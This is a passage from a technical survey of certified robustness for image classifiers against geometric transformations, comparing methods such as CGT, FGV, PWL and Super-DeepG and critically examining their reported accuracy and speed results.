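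Suppose there are two labels, and the true label's score lies between 2 and 3 while the other's lies between 0.5 and 1.5. At the midpoints, the margin is 1.5 and the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.20. In the worst case, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by raising the true label's score or by narrowing the intervals.

Ideally, the loss would average over all the pieces of the attack range, but 100,000 pieces per image are too many for training. CGT instead draws one random parameter $\theta$ from the range for each batch and bounds only the images close to it:

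$$L=\kappa\,\ell\bigl(f(g(\theta)),c\bigr)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(X_\nu(\theta)),c\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $g(\theta)$ the transformed image and $c$ its true label. $X_\nu(\theta)$ is the box of pixel intervals for all parameters from $\theta-\nu$ to $\theta+\nu$, and $\hat f$ gives the worst-case scores. Over many batches, the random pieces cover the whole parameter range. Training this way doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, so each test image still needs its own proof over every piece.

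Training starts with the ordinary loss alone. The weight $\kappa$ then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while $\nu$ grows from zero to its final value. Yang and colleagues choose that value by computing how wide the pixel intervals become and aiming for widths similar to the noise levels common in certified training against pixel changes. If the trained network does poorly on held-out images, they reduce $\nu$ and train again. For certification, they use pieces that are as wide as those in training or up to five times narrower.

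### What interval training does to a network

Interval bounds are loose mainly because they miss cancellations, as in the earlier example of two neurons with values $t$ and $1-t$, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1. If both neurons equal $t$ instead, nothing cancels, and the interval from 0 to 2 for their sum is exact.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analysed this effect for networks without ReLUs. With two layers, interval bounds are exact if and only if, for every input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons push the output in the same direction. Write $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the weight matrices of the layers and $\epsilon$ for the half-width of the input intervals. The half-widths of the smallest possible output box and of the interval bounds are then

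$$|W_2W_1|\,\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon ,$$

where the vertical bars turn every entry positive. The left side lets positive and negative paths cancel before taking absolute values, and the right side does not.

Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the two half-widths *tightness*. In an untrained network, it falls exponentially with depth. Training on interval bounds raises it almost to 1, whereas methods that don't use interval bounds barely change it. They confirmed this in experiments on ReLU networks. They studied pixel noise, but their explanation should also apply to CGT, which sends its boxes through the network in the same way.

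The tightness of interval bounds also explains the loss of clean accuracy. If the bounds are exact in a two-layer network with ten inputs and ten outputs, at most 19 of the 100 input-output effects are free to be positive or negative as the task requires. Mao and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the boxes used in training, so larger boxes should make a network easier to certify but less accurate.

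### Results on MNIST and CIFAR10

Yang and colleagues compared CGT networks certified by FGV with Balunović and colleagues' networks certified by DeepG. The architectures were the same. FGV certified all 10,000 test images of each dataset, while DeepG was fast enough for only 100. Accuracies are percentages of all images tested:

| Attack range (each ±) | DeepG's network, clean | DeepG, certified | CGT, clean | CGT, certified | DeepG, time per image | FGV, time per image |
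|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 99.1 | 86 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 19 s | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST: shift 2 pixels in both directions | 99.1 | 77 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 368 s | 0.0090 s |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3 | 34 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 155 s | 0.0048 s |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2 | 72 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 72 s | 0.024 s |
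| CIFAR10: rotation 10° | 71.2 | 65 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 78 s | 0.465 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5 | 39 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 19 s | 0.263 s |
| CIFAR10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2 | 43 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 163 s | 2.725 s |

On MNIST, certified accuracy rises in every row with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The biggest change is in the third row, where DeepG left two thirds of the images undecided. A different network with the same architecture is certified on 92.6 percent of images, so the transformation itself is evidently not too hard to certify.

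The gains on CIFAR10 are less uniform. On DeepG's 100 images, the CGT networks reached 49 percent for the four-parameter combination, compared with 43 percent for DeepG, but both reached 65 percent for rotation. The benefit for rotation is in clean accuracy, which is 9 points higher with CGT.

The advertised speed-ups of 60 to 42,600 times come from the last two columns, which compare how long DeepG and FGV take to fully certify an image, each on its own network. Yang and colleagues ran both on the same machine, but DeepG cannot compute its pixel bounds on a graphics card, and FGV's times are averages over large batches, so part of the ratio reflects hardware and batching. These also made a large difference in a separate test against Semantify-NN's algorithm, where FGV computed rotation bounds 8,600 to 20,600 times faster with the graphics card, but 135 to 221 times faster when both algorithms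 ran on an ordinary processor, one image at a time.

The speed-up is smallest on CIFAR10, where FGV needs far more pieces. Even there, FGV certifies the whole test set against rotation in a little over an hour, while DeepG would take nine days.

### The price in clean accuracy

The fairest measure of the price is a network of the same design trained only on randomly transformed images. Yang and colleagues give this comparison for two of the attack ranges and certify every network with FGV. "Intervals with augmentation" means training on equal intervals around every pixel of a transformed image, and "PGD with augmentation" is adversarial training on transformed images. All values are percentages:

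| Training | MNIST shifts, clean | MNIST shifts, certified | CIFAR10 rotation, clean | CIFAR10 rotation, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 99.4 | 0 | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| PGD with augmentation | 99.4 | 0 | 76.7 | 38.8 |
| Intervals with augmentation | 98.5 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| CGT | 99.2 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 63.2 |

For CIFAR10 rotation, CGT lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raises certified accuracy from almost zero to 63.2 percent. It also beats training with intervals of equal width by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues credit the geometric shape of their boxes, but size must matter too. The equal intervals were 0.016 wide, about 18 times as wide as the widest pixel interval in CGT's training boxes. Narrower equal intervals might have done much better.

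Training for certifiability lowers clean accuracy more when the transformation has more parameters, because dividing a parameter space of several dimensions into small boxes soon produces too many of them. For CIFAR10 rotation combined with shearing, the training boxes were on average 33 times wider than for rotation alone. That network has a clean accuracy of 70.1 percent, about 10 points below the rotation network, although its attack range is much smaller. When Yang and colleagues varied the box size for this combination, clean accuracy fell from 73.5 percent with the smallest boxes to 66.6 percent with the largest. Certified accuracy rose from 45.6 to 51.7 percent as the boxes grew, then fell to 50.8 percent.

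On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a much larger WideResNet:

| Attack range (each ±) | Seven layers, clean | Seven layers, certified | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing 2% | 27.3 | 18.7 | 35.5 | 25.7 |
| Scaling 2% | 26.1 | 15.2 | 33.1 | 21.3 |
| Rotation 5° | 26.0 | 13.1 | 32.2 | 17.4 |

These were the first deterministic geometric certificates beyond CIFAR10, but the networks misclassify about two thirds or more of the images before any transformation. The experiment includes no ordinarily trained network, so the share of these errors due to CGT is unknown. Cohen and colleagues tested a Tiny ImageNet network without geometric training that classified 59 of 100 images correctly, which suggests that CGT lowers accuracy much more in this experiment than on CIFAR10.

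Training with CGT takes little computation. One pass through the training data took 3.3 seconds on MNIST, compared with 1.5 seconds for plain augmentation, and 6.1 seconds on CIFAR10, compared with 5.1 seconds. The WideResNet took 98 seconds per pass on four A100 graphics cards, or a little over four hours for all 160 passes.

### Steering angles and robot arms

The same training works for a network that outputs a number. Yang and colleagues trained one on the Udacity driving dataset to predict a steering angle from a 200×66-pixel road image, and certified it against rotations of up to ±2 degrees. The certificate is an interval that contains every steering angle the network can output for the rotated image. The training loss penalises the distance from each end of this interval to the correct angle.

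| Training | Average error | Certified error | Average width of the certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Without CGT, the certificates are useless because their 180-degree intervals include every steering angle from full left to full right. CGT also gives a lower ordinary error than plain augmentation, apparently because it reduces overfitting. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off neurons during training, lowers the error further.

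The certified error can understate the average worst-case error. Yang and colleagues average the errors at the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately, then report the larger average. If the lower end is 10 degrees off and the upper end 2 degrees off on half the images, and the reverse is true on the other half, this measure gives 6 degrees, although the worst case is 10 on every image. Because the prediction for the unrotated image lies inside the interval, the average worst-case error is at most the sum of the other two columns, 5.36 + 5.43, or 10.8 degrees.

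Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to robots, with a weaker guarantee, in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They want a robot arm to act in nearly the same way when its camera has shifted or turned slightly. A large network compresses each camera image into a few numbers. They leave this network unchanged, because bounds computed through it would be too loose and take too long to compute. Instead, they measure how far random camera movements change the numbers, put a box of that size around them, and pass the box through the small network that chooses the robot's actions. Training penalises the width of the resulting range of actions whenever it exceeds a target.

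The box covers only about 95 percent of the changes measured, so it cannot support a deterministic proof. The final guarantee comes from *conformal calibration*, which runs the trained robot with random camera positions and records the largest change in its actions on each run. With 99 runs, the largest change on a new run will be no more than the 90th smallest of these values with a probability of at least 90 percent. As with CC-Cert, the guarantee applies to random camera positions, not the worst one. In simulated manipulation tasks, this training gave a smaller limit than three alternatives, including adversarial training, and the robot could still do its tasks.

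### Invariance by design

A network's architecture can also provide a guarantee, so that individual images need no proof. Convolution layers treat every position alike, so when an image moves by a whole pixel, their output moves with it. Most networks lose this property when they shrink the output by keeping only every second pixel, because a shift changes which pixels they keep.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solve this with *adaptive polyphase sampling*. Keeping the first and third pixels of the row 0, 3, 0, 1 gives 0, 0. If the row moves one place to the right and the last pixel re-enters on the left, it becomes 1, 0, 3, 0, and the same rule gives 1, 3. Adaptive sampling compares the first and third pixels with the second and fourth, and keeps the pair with the larger sum of squares. It gets 3, 1 from the original row and 1, 3 from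 the shifted one. These are the same numbers in shifted positions, and a final layer that averages over all positions removes the difference. An image has four possible selections instead of two.

The guarantee covers every cyclic whole-pixel shift, even before training, so certified accuracy for these shifts equals clean accuracy. It can fail only when two selections tie. On ImageNet, ties changed the result for at most 10 of 50,000 images, and only in versions that also blurred the image. On CIFAR10, a ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling had a clean accuracy of 94.0 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the ordinary version. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) keeps the guarantee but trains the network to choose among the selections.

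The guarantee fails when images have realistic borders. When Chaman and Dokmanić used black padding and random crops with shifts of a few pixels, the same type of network gave an image and its shifted copy the same label only 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for the ordinary network. The small differences at the border grow from layer to layer and spread across the whole image. The guarantee also fails for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, because interpolation changes the pixel values, as Michaeli and Soudry's half-pixel test showed.

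For rotations, the free guarantee covers quarter turns, which map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself. *Rotation-equivariant* layers apply each filter in all four orientations, so turning the image only rearranges their output. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) points out that shrinking layers can destroy this property too, depending on the image size, and that one such layer voids the guarantee for the entire network. For example, a layer that combines pixels in pairs groups a row of four as 1–2 and 3–4 from either end. It groups a row of five as 1–2 and 3–4 from the left but as 5–4 and 3–2 from the right, so turning the image changes the result. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021), Xu, Kim and colleagues designed shrinking layers that preserve the property exactly for shifts, rotations and other groups of transformations.

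These layers guarantee nothing about a 10-degree rotation, because it requires interpolation, but they can still shorten a proof. Rotating an image by 100 degrees gives exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 10 degrees and then by 90, provided the padding is the same on all sides. A network with the quarter-turn guarantee therefore only has to be certified from −45 to 45 degrees to be robust at every angle. This is useful for aerial photographs, but a digit classifier with the same guarantee could not tell a 6 from a 9, since a half turn changes one into the other.

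## Tighter and faster pixel bounds, 2024 to 2026

Certified training doesn't help when a network has to be certified as it is, so the pixel bounds have to improve instead. Two methods build on DeepG to do this. The piecewise linear method (PWL) of Batten and colleagues encloses each pixel curve between more lines, so the attack range needs less splitting. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, keeps DeepG's single line on each side but computes it fast enough to split the range much more finely.

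### Several lines on one side

PWL bounds the pixel curve $p(\theta)$ with $q$ lines on each side:

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\bigl(\underline w_j\cdot\theta+\underline b_j\bigr)\;\le\;p(\theta)\;\le\;\min_{j=1,\dots,q}\bigl(\overline w_j\cdot\theta+\overline b_j\bigr).$$

At each parameter, the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper lines set the limits.

The MNIST pixel used earlier to explain DeepG had the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best single line above these samples is $1.02-0.25\,\theta$. It follows the flat part of the curve closely, but at 0.7 radians it reaches 0.85, almost twice the true value. Adding the line $1.665-1.75\,\theta$ lowers the upper bound there to 0.44. A second line below the curve would not tighten the lower bound. The curve bulges upwards, so any line that stays below both end samples also stays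 below the line connecting them, which is DeepG's $1.07-0.9\,\theta$.

Each line must hold over the whole piece of the attack range. The line $1-0.2\,\theta$ is a tight lower bound for the first three samples, but at 0.7 radians it would require the pixel to be at least 0.86, so a verifier that used it would exclude real rotated images. Applying it only below 0.4 radians would mean splitting the range and treating small and large angles separately.

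Fitting all the lines together is hard because the best position of each line depends on where the others take over. Batten and colleagues therefore divide the piece into sub-ranges and fit one line for each. Each line minimises the average gap to the samples in its own sub-range, but must stay on the correct side of every sample in the piece. Each fit is a linear program like DeepG's. They prove that some choice of sub-ranges gives the same result as fitting all the lines together, but finding that choice is impractical, so they use a rule of thumb. They first fit a single upper line and a single lower line to the whole piece. They then divide the piece at the sample farthest above the single lower line to fit the upper lines, and at the sample farthest below the single upper line to fit the lower lines. In the example, the sample at 0.4 radians is farthest above the lower line, by 0.21,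 and dividing there produces the two upper lines given above.

PWL makes its lines sound with the same kind of branch-and-bound search and shift as DeepG. It has to check each lower line only where that line is the highest, because anywhere else, if the line rises above the curve, another line does so by more. Checking two lines therefore takes about as long as checking one.

The experiments used two lines, apparently on only one side of each pixel curve. The appendix describes a single piecewise bound per pixel, and Durand and colleagues, who re-implemented the method, list using two lines on both sides as one of their changes.

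Each line holds over the whole piece, so the region between the lines is always convex. Adding lines can therefore tighten the region only until it matches the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the curve. When a curve rises and falls many times, its hull is wide, and two lines on the same side end up almost parallel. Batten and colleagues measured how much less area PWL encloses than single lines. The relative reduction in area kept growing up to 15 degrees for rotation, but for scaling it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then shrank.

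### What the extra lines gain

DeepPoly keeps one lower and one upper line per neuron, so it cannot use several lower or upper lines for the same pixel. Batten and colleagues used VENUS, a verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program and can add each line as a constraint. They also constrained each pixel to its permitted range of values, because sloping lines alone can allow values outside it.

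In their main test, they gave VENUS the whole attack range at once, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table shows the results for a network with two convolutional layers on 50 MNIST images. The numbers after the transformations come from the paper, which gives no unit for shifts.

| Transformation | Certified, single lines | Certified, PWL | Time, single lines | Time, PWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
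| Rotation 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shearing 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Shift 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The abstract's claim that PWL resolves "up to 32% more verification cases" matches the rows for shearing and shifts. It means 32 percentage points, or 16 of the 50 images. Tighter bounds also shorten the average solving time, because the solver reaches a proof sooner, but the average is still between 17 and 28 minutes per image. Computing the bounds also takes time, though Durand and colleagues later cut this step from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds per MNIST image for rotations of 5 degrees.

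The gain depends on the network. On a two-layer fully connected network, PWL certified at most 6 percentage points more of the images than single lines did, and on a six-layer one it never certified more than 2 percent of the images.

VENUS is a *complete* verifier. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an image in the enclosing region that the network gets wrong. Batten and colleagues count the second outcome as "falsified", but the transformation cannot produce some of these images. For shearing on the two-layer network, VENUS falsified 80 percent of cases with single lines and 74 percent with PWL, and certified the rest. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of the cases falsified with single lines were safe. The higher falsification rates for PWL on the six-layer network are therefore weak evidence of real failures.

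Batten and colleagues also ran two of DeepG's benchmarks with splitting. The values are certified shares in percent:

| Attack range (each ±) | DeepG with DeepPoly | Single lines with VENUS | PWL with VENUS | PWL time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 28.3 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 54.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 204.9 s |

The middle column separates the effect of the verifier from that of the extra line. On CIFAR10, PWL certifies 11.8 points more than DeepG, but 10.8 points come from the stronger verifier and the added limits on pixel values. On MNIST, the verifier adds three images and the extra line two. For MNIST, Batten and colleagues describe ten pieces of 3 degrees, but ten pieces must be 6 degrees wide to cover the range from −30 to 30. They say the extra line adds little because most pixel curves are nearly straight over such narrow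 pieces.

### Replacing the linear program with a formula

Super-DeepG follows DeepG's three steps but replaces the linear program that fits each line and the search that bounds the line's worst violation, because neither runs well on a graphics card.

The linear program is unnecessary because the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If a lower line touches none, and its smallest distance below a sample is $\delta$, then raising it by $\delta/2$ keeps it below every sample and reduces the average gap by $\delta/2$, so it is not the best line.

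Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample in turn as the point of contact. Once the line has to pass through the sample with parameter $\theta_p$ and value $v_p$, only its slope $a$ is unknown. The samples to the right limit how steeply the line may rise, and those to the left limit how steeply it may fall:

$$\max_{\theta_k<\theta_p}\frac{v_p-v_k}{\theta_p-\theta_k}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\min_{\theta_k>\theta_p}\frac{v_k-v_p}{\theta_k-\theta_p}.$$

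If the left side exceeds the right, no valid line passes through that sample. Otherwise, the best slope is at one end of the interval. The average gap is smallest when the line is as high as possible at the average sampled parameter, so the best slope is the largest allowed if the sample is to the left of that average and the smallest if it is to the right. The published formula reverses these two cases. This is probably a misprint, because for the leftmost sample it would require a limit from samples further left, which do not exist.

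In the MNIST example, the slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line cannot rise above any sample, so its slope can be at most −0.9. The first sample is to the left of the average angle of 0.38 radians, so the program uses this maximum slope and gets $1.07-0.9\,\theta$, the same line that DeepG found by linear programming. No valid line passes through any of the three middle samples, and the last sample gives the same line as the first.

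With $d$ parameters, at least one best plane passes through $d+1$ samples. The program tries every group of $d+1$ samples, solves a small system of equations for each and discards any plane that rises above another sample. For a shift in two directions, 10 samples form 120 groups of three, but 1,000 samples form 166 million. However, for MNIST rotations split into 6-degree pieces, Cohen and colleagues saw no major improvement beyond 10 samples, and with half-degree pieces the number of samples made no difference.

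### A uniform mesh instead of a search

Each step of DeepG's search depends on the previous one, so the search is hard to run in parallel. Super-DeepG instead cuts the piece into $N$ equal segments and checks all their midpoints at once.

Let $r(\theta)$ be the height of the pixel curve above the fitted lower line, $L$ a Lipschitz constant for $r$, and $w$ the width of the piece. No parameter is further than $w/2N$ from a midpoint $m_i$, so

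$$\min_{\theta}\,r(\theta)\;\ge\;\min_{i}\,r(m_i)-\frac{L\,w}{2N}.$$

The program adds the right side to the line's constant term, which lowers the line whenever the right side is negative. To keep the error from the mesh within DeepG's tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of segments must satisfy

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{L\,w}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For MNIST rotations, the largest Lipschitz constant Cohen and colleagues found for any pixel was 29 per radian. With pieces of 1 degree (0.0175 radians) and a tolerance of 0.001, the rule gives about 253 segments. They list 247, apparently because they rounded a degree to 0.017 radians. This makes the bound very slightly looser than intended, but it is still sound because the correction holds for any $N$.

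To check the mesh, the program rotates the image about 250 times for each piece and compares every pixel with its lines. A search would need fewer evaluations for most pixels, but a graphics card can do all the mesh evaluations at once. The program tightens the correction further by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each segment, using code from PWL.

A mesh takes much more computation as parameters are added, because $N$ segments along each of $d$ parameters make $N^d$ cells. With 250 segments along each of four parameters, each piece would have almost 4 billion cells. Cohen and colleagues report results for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts separately, but not for combinations such as DeepG's four-parameter benchmarks.

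To use Super-DeepG, a user adds the transformation as a layer in front of the network, as in Semantify-NN. The verifier auto_LiRPA then runs CROWN on the combined network. Unlike Semantify-NN's layers, the Super-DeepG layer bounds the whole transformation at once.

### Super-DeepG and DeepG compared

Cohen and colleagues ran both programs with equivalent settings on the first 100 test images, using networks that Balunović and colleagues had trained. Certified accuracies are percentages of all images, and times are totals per image. The last column gives Super-DeepG's time when it used only 10 samples to fit each line. Using so few samples never changed the certified accuracy.

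| Attack range (each ±) | Piece width | Clean accuracy | DeepG, certified | DeepG, time | Super-DeepG, certified | Super-DeepG, time | Time with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 1° | 98 | 98 | 210.72 s | 98 | – | 0.40 s |
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 6° | 98 | 86 | 48.38 s | 86 | 1.14 s | 0.13 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 10° | 1° | 74 | 65 | 2,389.70 s | 65 | 7.58 s | 1.90 s |
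| MNIST: scaling 2% | 4% | 100 | 98 | 4.25 s | 99 | 0.16 s | 0.063 s |
| CIFAR10: scaling 1% | 1% | 79 | 69 | 248.13 s | 75 | 0.83 s | 0.20 s |
| MNIST: shearing 2% | 4% | 100 | 98 | 4.30 s | 100 | 0.16 s | 0.065 s |
| CIFAR10: shearing 2% | 2% | 72 | 69 | 278.29 s | 69 | 0.71 s | 0.18 s |
| MNIST: shift 1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixels | 99 | 98 | 460.93 s | 98 | 1.34 s | – |

Super-DeepG certifies at least as many images in every row. The six extra images for CIFAR10 scaling may come from the mesh, which is fine enough for the steepest pixel in the test set and so finer than the others need. The two programs also use different verifiers.

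The advertised speed-up of 526 times comes from the first row, but DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a Tesla V100 graphics card. Cohen and colleagues give no times for Super-DeepG on an ordinary processor, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up comes from the new formulas rather than the change of hardware. They also acknowledge that DeepG ran more slowly for them than in the original paper, partly because their processor was weaker.

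For CIFAR10 rotations, Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG, which also certified 65 percent in their run, possibly with coarser settings. Super-DeepG's 1.90 seconds is about 41 times faster than that, whereas the times in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,200. Even a 41-fold speedup cuts the time for the whole CIFAR10 test set from nine days to a little over five hours.

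### Tight bounds or fine splits

The two rotation rows for MNIST allow a comparison with PWL. Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL themselves because it depends on a verifier they could not get to work, so they used its published results:

| Method | Piece width | Samples per line | Mesh segments | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWL | 6° | – | – | 91% | 28.3 s |
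| Super-DeepG | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98% | 8.54 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 10 | 250 | 98% | 0.40 s |

At equal piece width, PWL's tighter bounds and stronger verifier certify five more images than single lines. With 1-degree pieces, single lines certify all 98 correctly classified images, about 70 times faster than PWL's published time. Fitting the lines and checking the mesh less carefully does not reduce the number certified at this width.

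Finer pieces help so much because the error of a straight-line approximation shrinks with the square of the piece's width where the pixel curve is smooth. If the curve's slope changes at a constant rate $c$, a line joining two points on the curve a distance $w$ apart is off by at most $cw^2/8$. Cutting a piece into six therefore divides this error by 36. Adding a second line on the same piece divides it by about four at best, and only on the side towards which the curve bulges. At a kink, the error shrinks only in proportion to the width, but splitting still helps on both sides. Finer pieces also tighten the bounds inside the network and lessen the averaging problem that Mohapatra and colleagues identified.

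Batten and colleagues had argued for the opposite strategy, using more lines instead of more pieces, because every piece needs its own run of the verifier while extra lines need only a few more small linear programs. That makes sense for VENUS, which can spend many minutes on one run. Runs are much faster with CROWN on a graphics card, where Super-DeepG processed 60 pieces in 0.40 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds each.

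This settles the question for rotations of small images, but not for combinations of transformations. Cutting every piece into six along each of four parameters multiplies the number of pieces by 1,296, so tighter bounds could still be worth the extra computation for such combinations. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on one.

### Against the Fast Geometric Verifier

Yang and colleagues, who built the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) and Certified Geometric Training (CGT), had concluded that training a network for certification is more effective than tightening the bounds. Cohen and colleagues tested this conclusion on networks trained for certification and on networks that were not.

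On networks trained with CGT, Super-DeepG's piece width was adjusted until it and FGV certified about the same share of images. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, FGV took 0.0020 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.17. For CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, the two were nearly equal, at 1.04 and 0.97 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, FGV was 1.6 to 3.2 times faster.

The next table covers networks without CGT. For FGV, it gives the best result at any piece width and the shortest time in which FGV reached it. Accuracies are percentages of the first 100 test images:

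| Attack range (each ±) | Clean accuracy | FGV, certified | FGV, time | Super-DeepG, certified | Super-DeepG, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 98 | 70 | 2.81 s | 98 | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 10° | 74 | 23 | 44.40 s | 65 | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR10: scaling 1% | 79 | 24 | 2.02 s | 75 | 0.20 s |
| CIFAR10: shearing 2% | 72 | 23 | 7.54 s | 69 | 0.18 s |
| Tiny ImageNet: rotation 5° | 59 | 10 | about 10 s | 18 | 3.73 s |
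| Tiny ImageNet: scaling 2% | 59 | 35 | 12.96 s | 36 | 4.34 s |
| Tiny ImageNet: shearing 2% | 59 | 47 | 8.96 s | 48 | 3.16 s |

On CIFAR10, FGV certified 6 percent of images against rotation when the range of angles was split into pieces 0.002 degrees wide. It certified 19 percent with pieces of 0.0002 degrees and 23 percent with pieces of 0.00002 degrees. Making the pieces another ten times narrower, which required ten million of them, took 443 seconds per image and did not increase the percentage certified.

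Cohen and colleagues do not explain this plateau, and loose intervals alone should not cause it. Super-DeepG proved that the margin stays positive over the whole range for 65 of the images. In exact arithmetic, sufficiently narrow intervals would therefore certify all 65 too, and each tenfold reduction in width should certify some more of them. Rounding errors or some other software limit may contribute. The plateau matters little in practice because FGV is already slower and much less successful than Super-DeepG before reaching it.

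The gap is much smaller on Tiny ImageNet. For scaling and shearing, the number of images FGV certifies is within one of Super-DeepG's total, but FGV takes about three times as long. For rotation, FGV ran out of memory before it could use narrower pieces. Super-DeepG needed pieces of 0.02 degrees, or 500 per image, to certify 18 percent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The network's clean accuracy is 59 percent, so Super-DeepG certified 31 percent of the images the network classified correctly.

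These results also cast doubt on the value of CGT for harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, the network without geometric training reaches a certified accuracy of 18 percent for rotation and 48 percent for shearing, compared with 13.1 and 18.7 percent for Yang and colleagues' seven-layer CGT network. Tighter bounds cannot explain the difference for shearing, because FGV alone certifies 47 percent on the network without geometric training. The comparison is rough, because one evaluation used 100 images and the other 10,000, and the networks may differ in more than their geometric training. But at least on this dataset, CGT seems to have lost more by lowering clean accuracy than it gained by making the network easier to certify.

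## Smooth deformations and camera motion, 2021 to 2026

Rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing move all the pixels of an image according to a few shared parameters. Describing the distortion caused by hot air above a road or a wavy sheet of paper takes a displacement field, which gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement. For an MNIST image, that makes 1,568 parameters. Splitting the parameter ranges into smaller pieces is infeasible with so many, because halving each range just once would produce 2 to the power of 1,568 pieces.

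Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, gave the first deterministic certificates for displacement fields. The certificates cover fields in which no source point moves by more than $\delta$ pixels horizontally or vertically, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most $\gamma$ in each direction. Without the second limit, neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions, which gives a ragged image that no smooth deformation would produce. A plain shift satisfies this limit even with $\gamma=0$.

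### Bounds for pixels that move separately

If $\delta$ is 0.5, each source point can reach any position in a square one pixel wide. Inside a single square of the pixel grid, bilinear interpolation at the point $(v,w)$ has the form

$$A+Bv+Cw+Dvw.$$

Bilinear interpolation is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so its highest and lowest values over any rectangle inside a grid square are always reached at the rectangle's corners. The square of reachable positions overlaps four grid squares, which divide it into four rectangles with nine distinct corners. Checking those nine points gives the exact range of the pixel.

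A box of pixel intervals contains many images that no rotation angle produces. When the pixels of a grey image move independently, the box contains only images that those movements can produce, because each pixel can take any value in its interval regardless of the others. For a colour image, the box is somewhat too large because each pixel's three channels move together.

The box is also too large when the deformation has to be smooth. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value that are linear in the pixel's displacement. The gap between the value and such a bound has the same form as the formula above, so they only need to check the bound at the corners and can skip DeepG's search for the worst violation.

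Their worked example shows how smoothness then helps. Suppose the margin is $x_1-x_0-0.125$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are neighbouring pixels. When the source points move by up to half a pixel, $x_0$ lies between 0 and 0.25 and $x_1$ between 0.25 and 0.75, so intervals give a lower bound of −0.125 and no proof. Let $v$ and $w$ be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The linear bounds are $x_0\le 0.125+0.25v$ and $x_1\ge 0.5+0.5w$, so the margin is at least

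$$0.25+0.5w-0.25v.$$

This still falls to −0.125 when $w=-0.5$ and $v=0.5$. But if neighbouring displacements may differ by at most 0.25, $v$ cannot exceed −0.25 when $w=-0.5$. The lower bound then rises to 0.0625, which completes the proof.

### Certified displacements of less than a pixel

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 images per dataset with DeepPoly and with an exact verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, which had five minutes per image. The MNIST network has a clean accuracy of 97.5 percent and the CIFAR10 network one of 43.6 percent. The last four columns give the percentage of images certified:

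| Largest displacement $\delta$ (pixels) | Largest difference between neighbours $\gamma$ (pixels) | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, exact verifier | CIFAR10, DeepPoly | CIFAR10, exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no limit | 51 | 97 | 51 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78 | 98 | 53 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92 | 98 | 58 | 73 |
| 0.5 | no limit | 0 | 76 | 29 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 85 | 30 | 42 |
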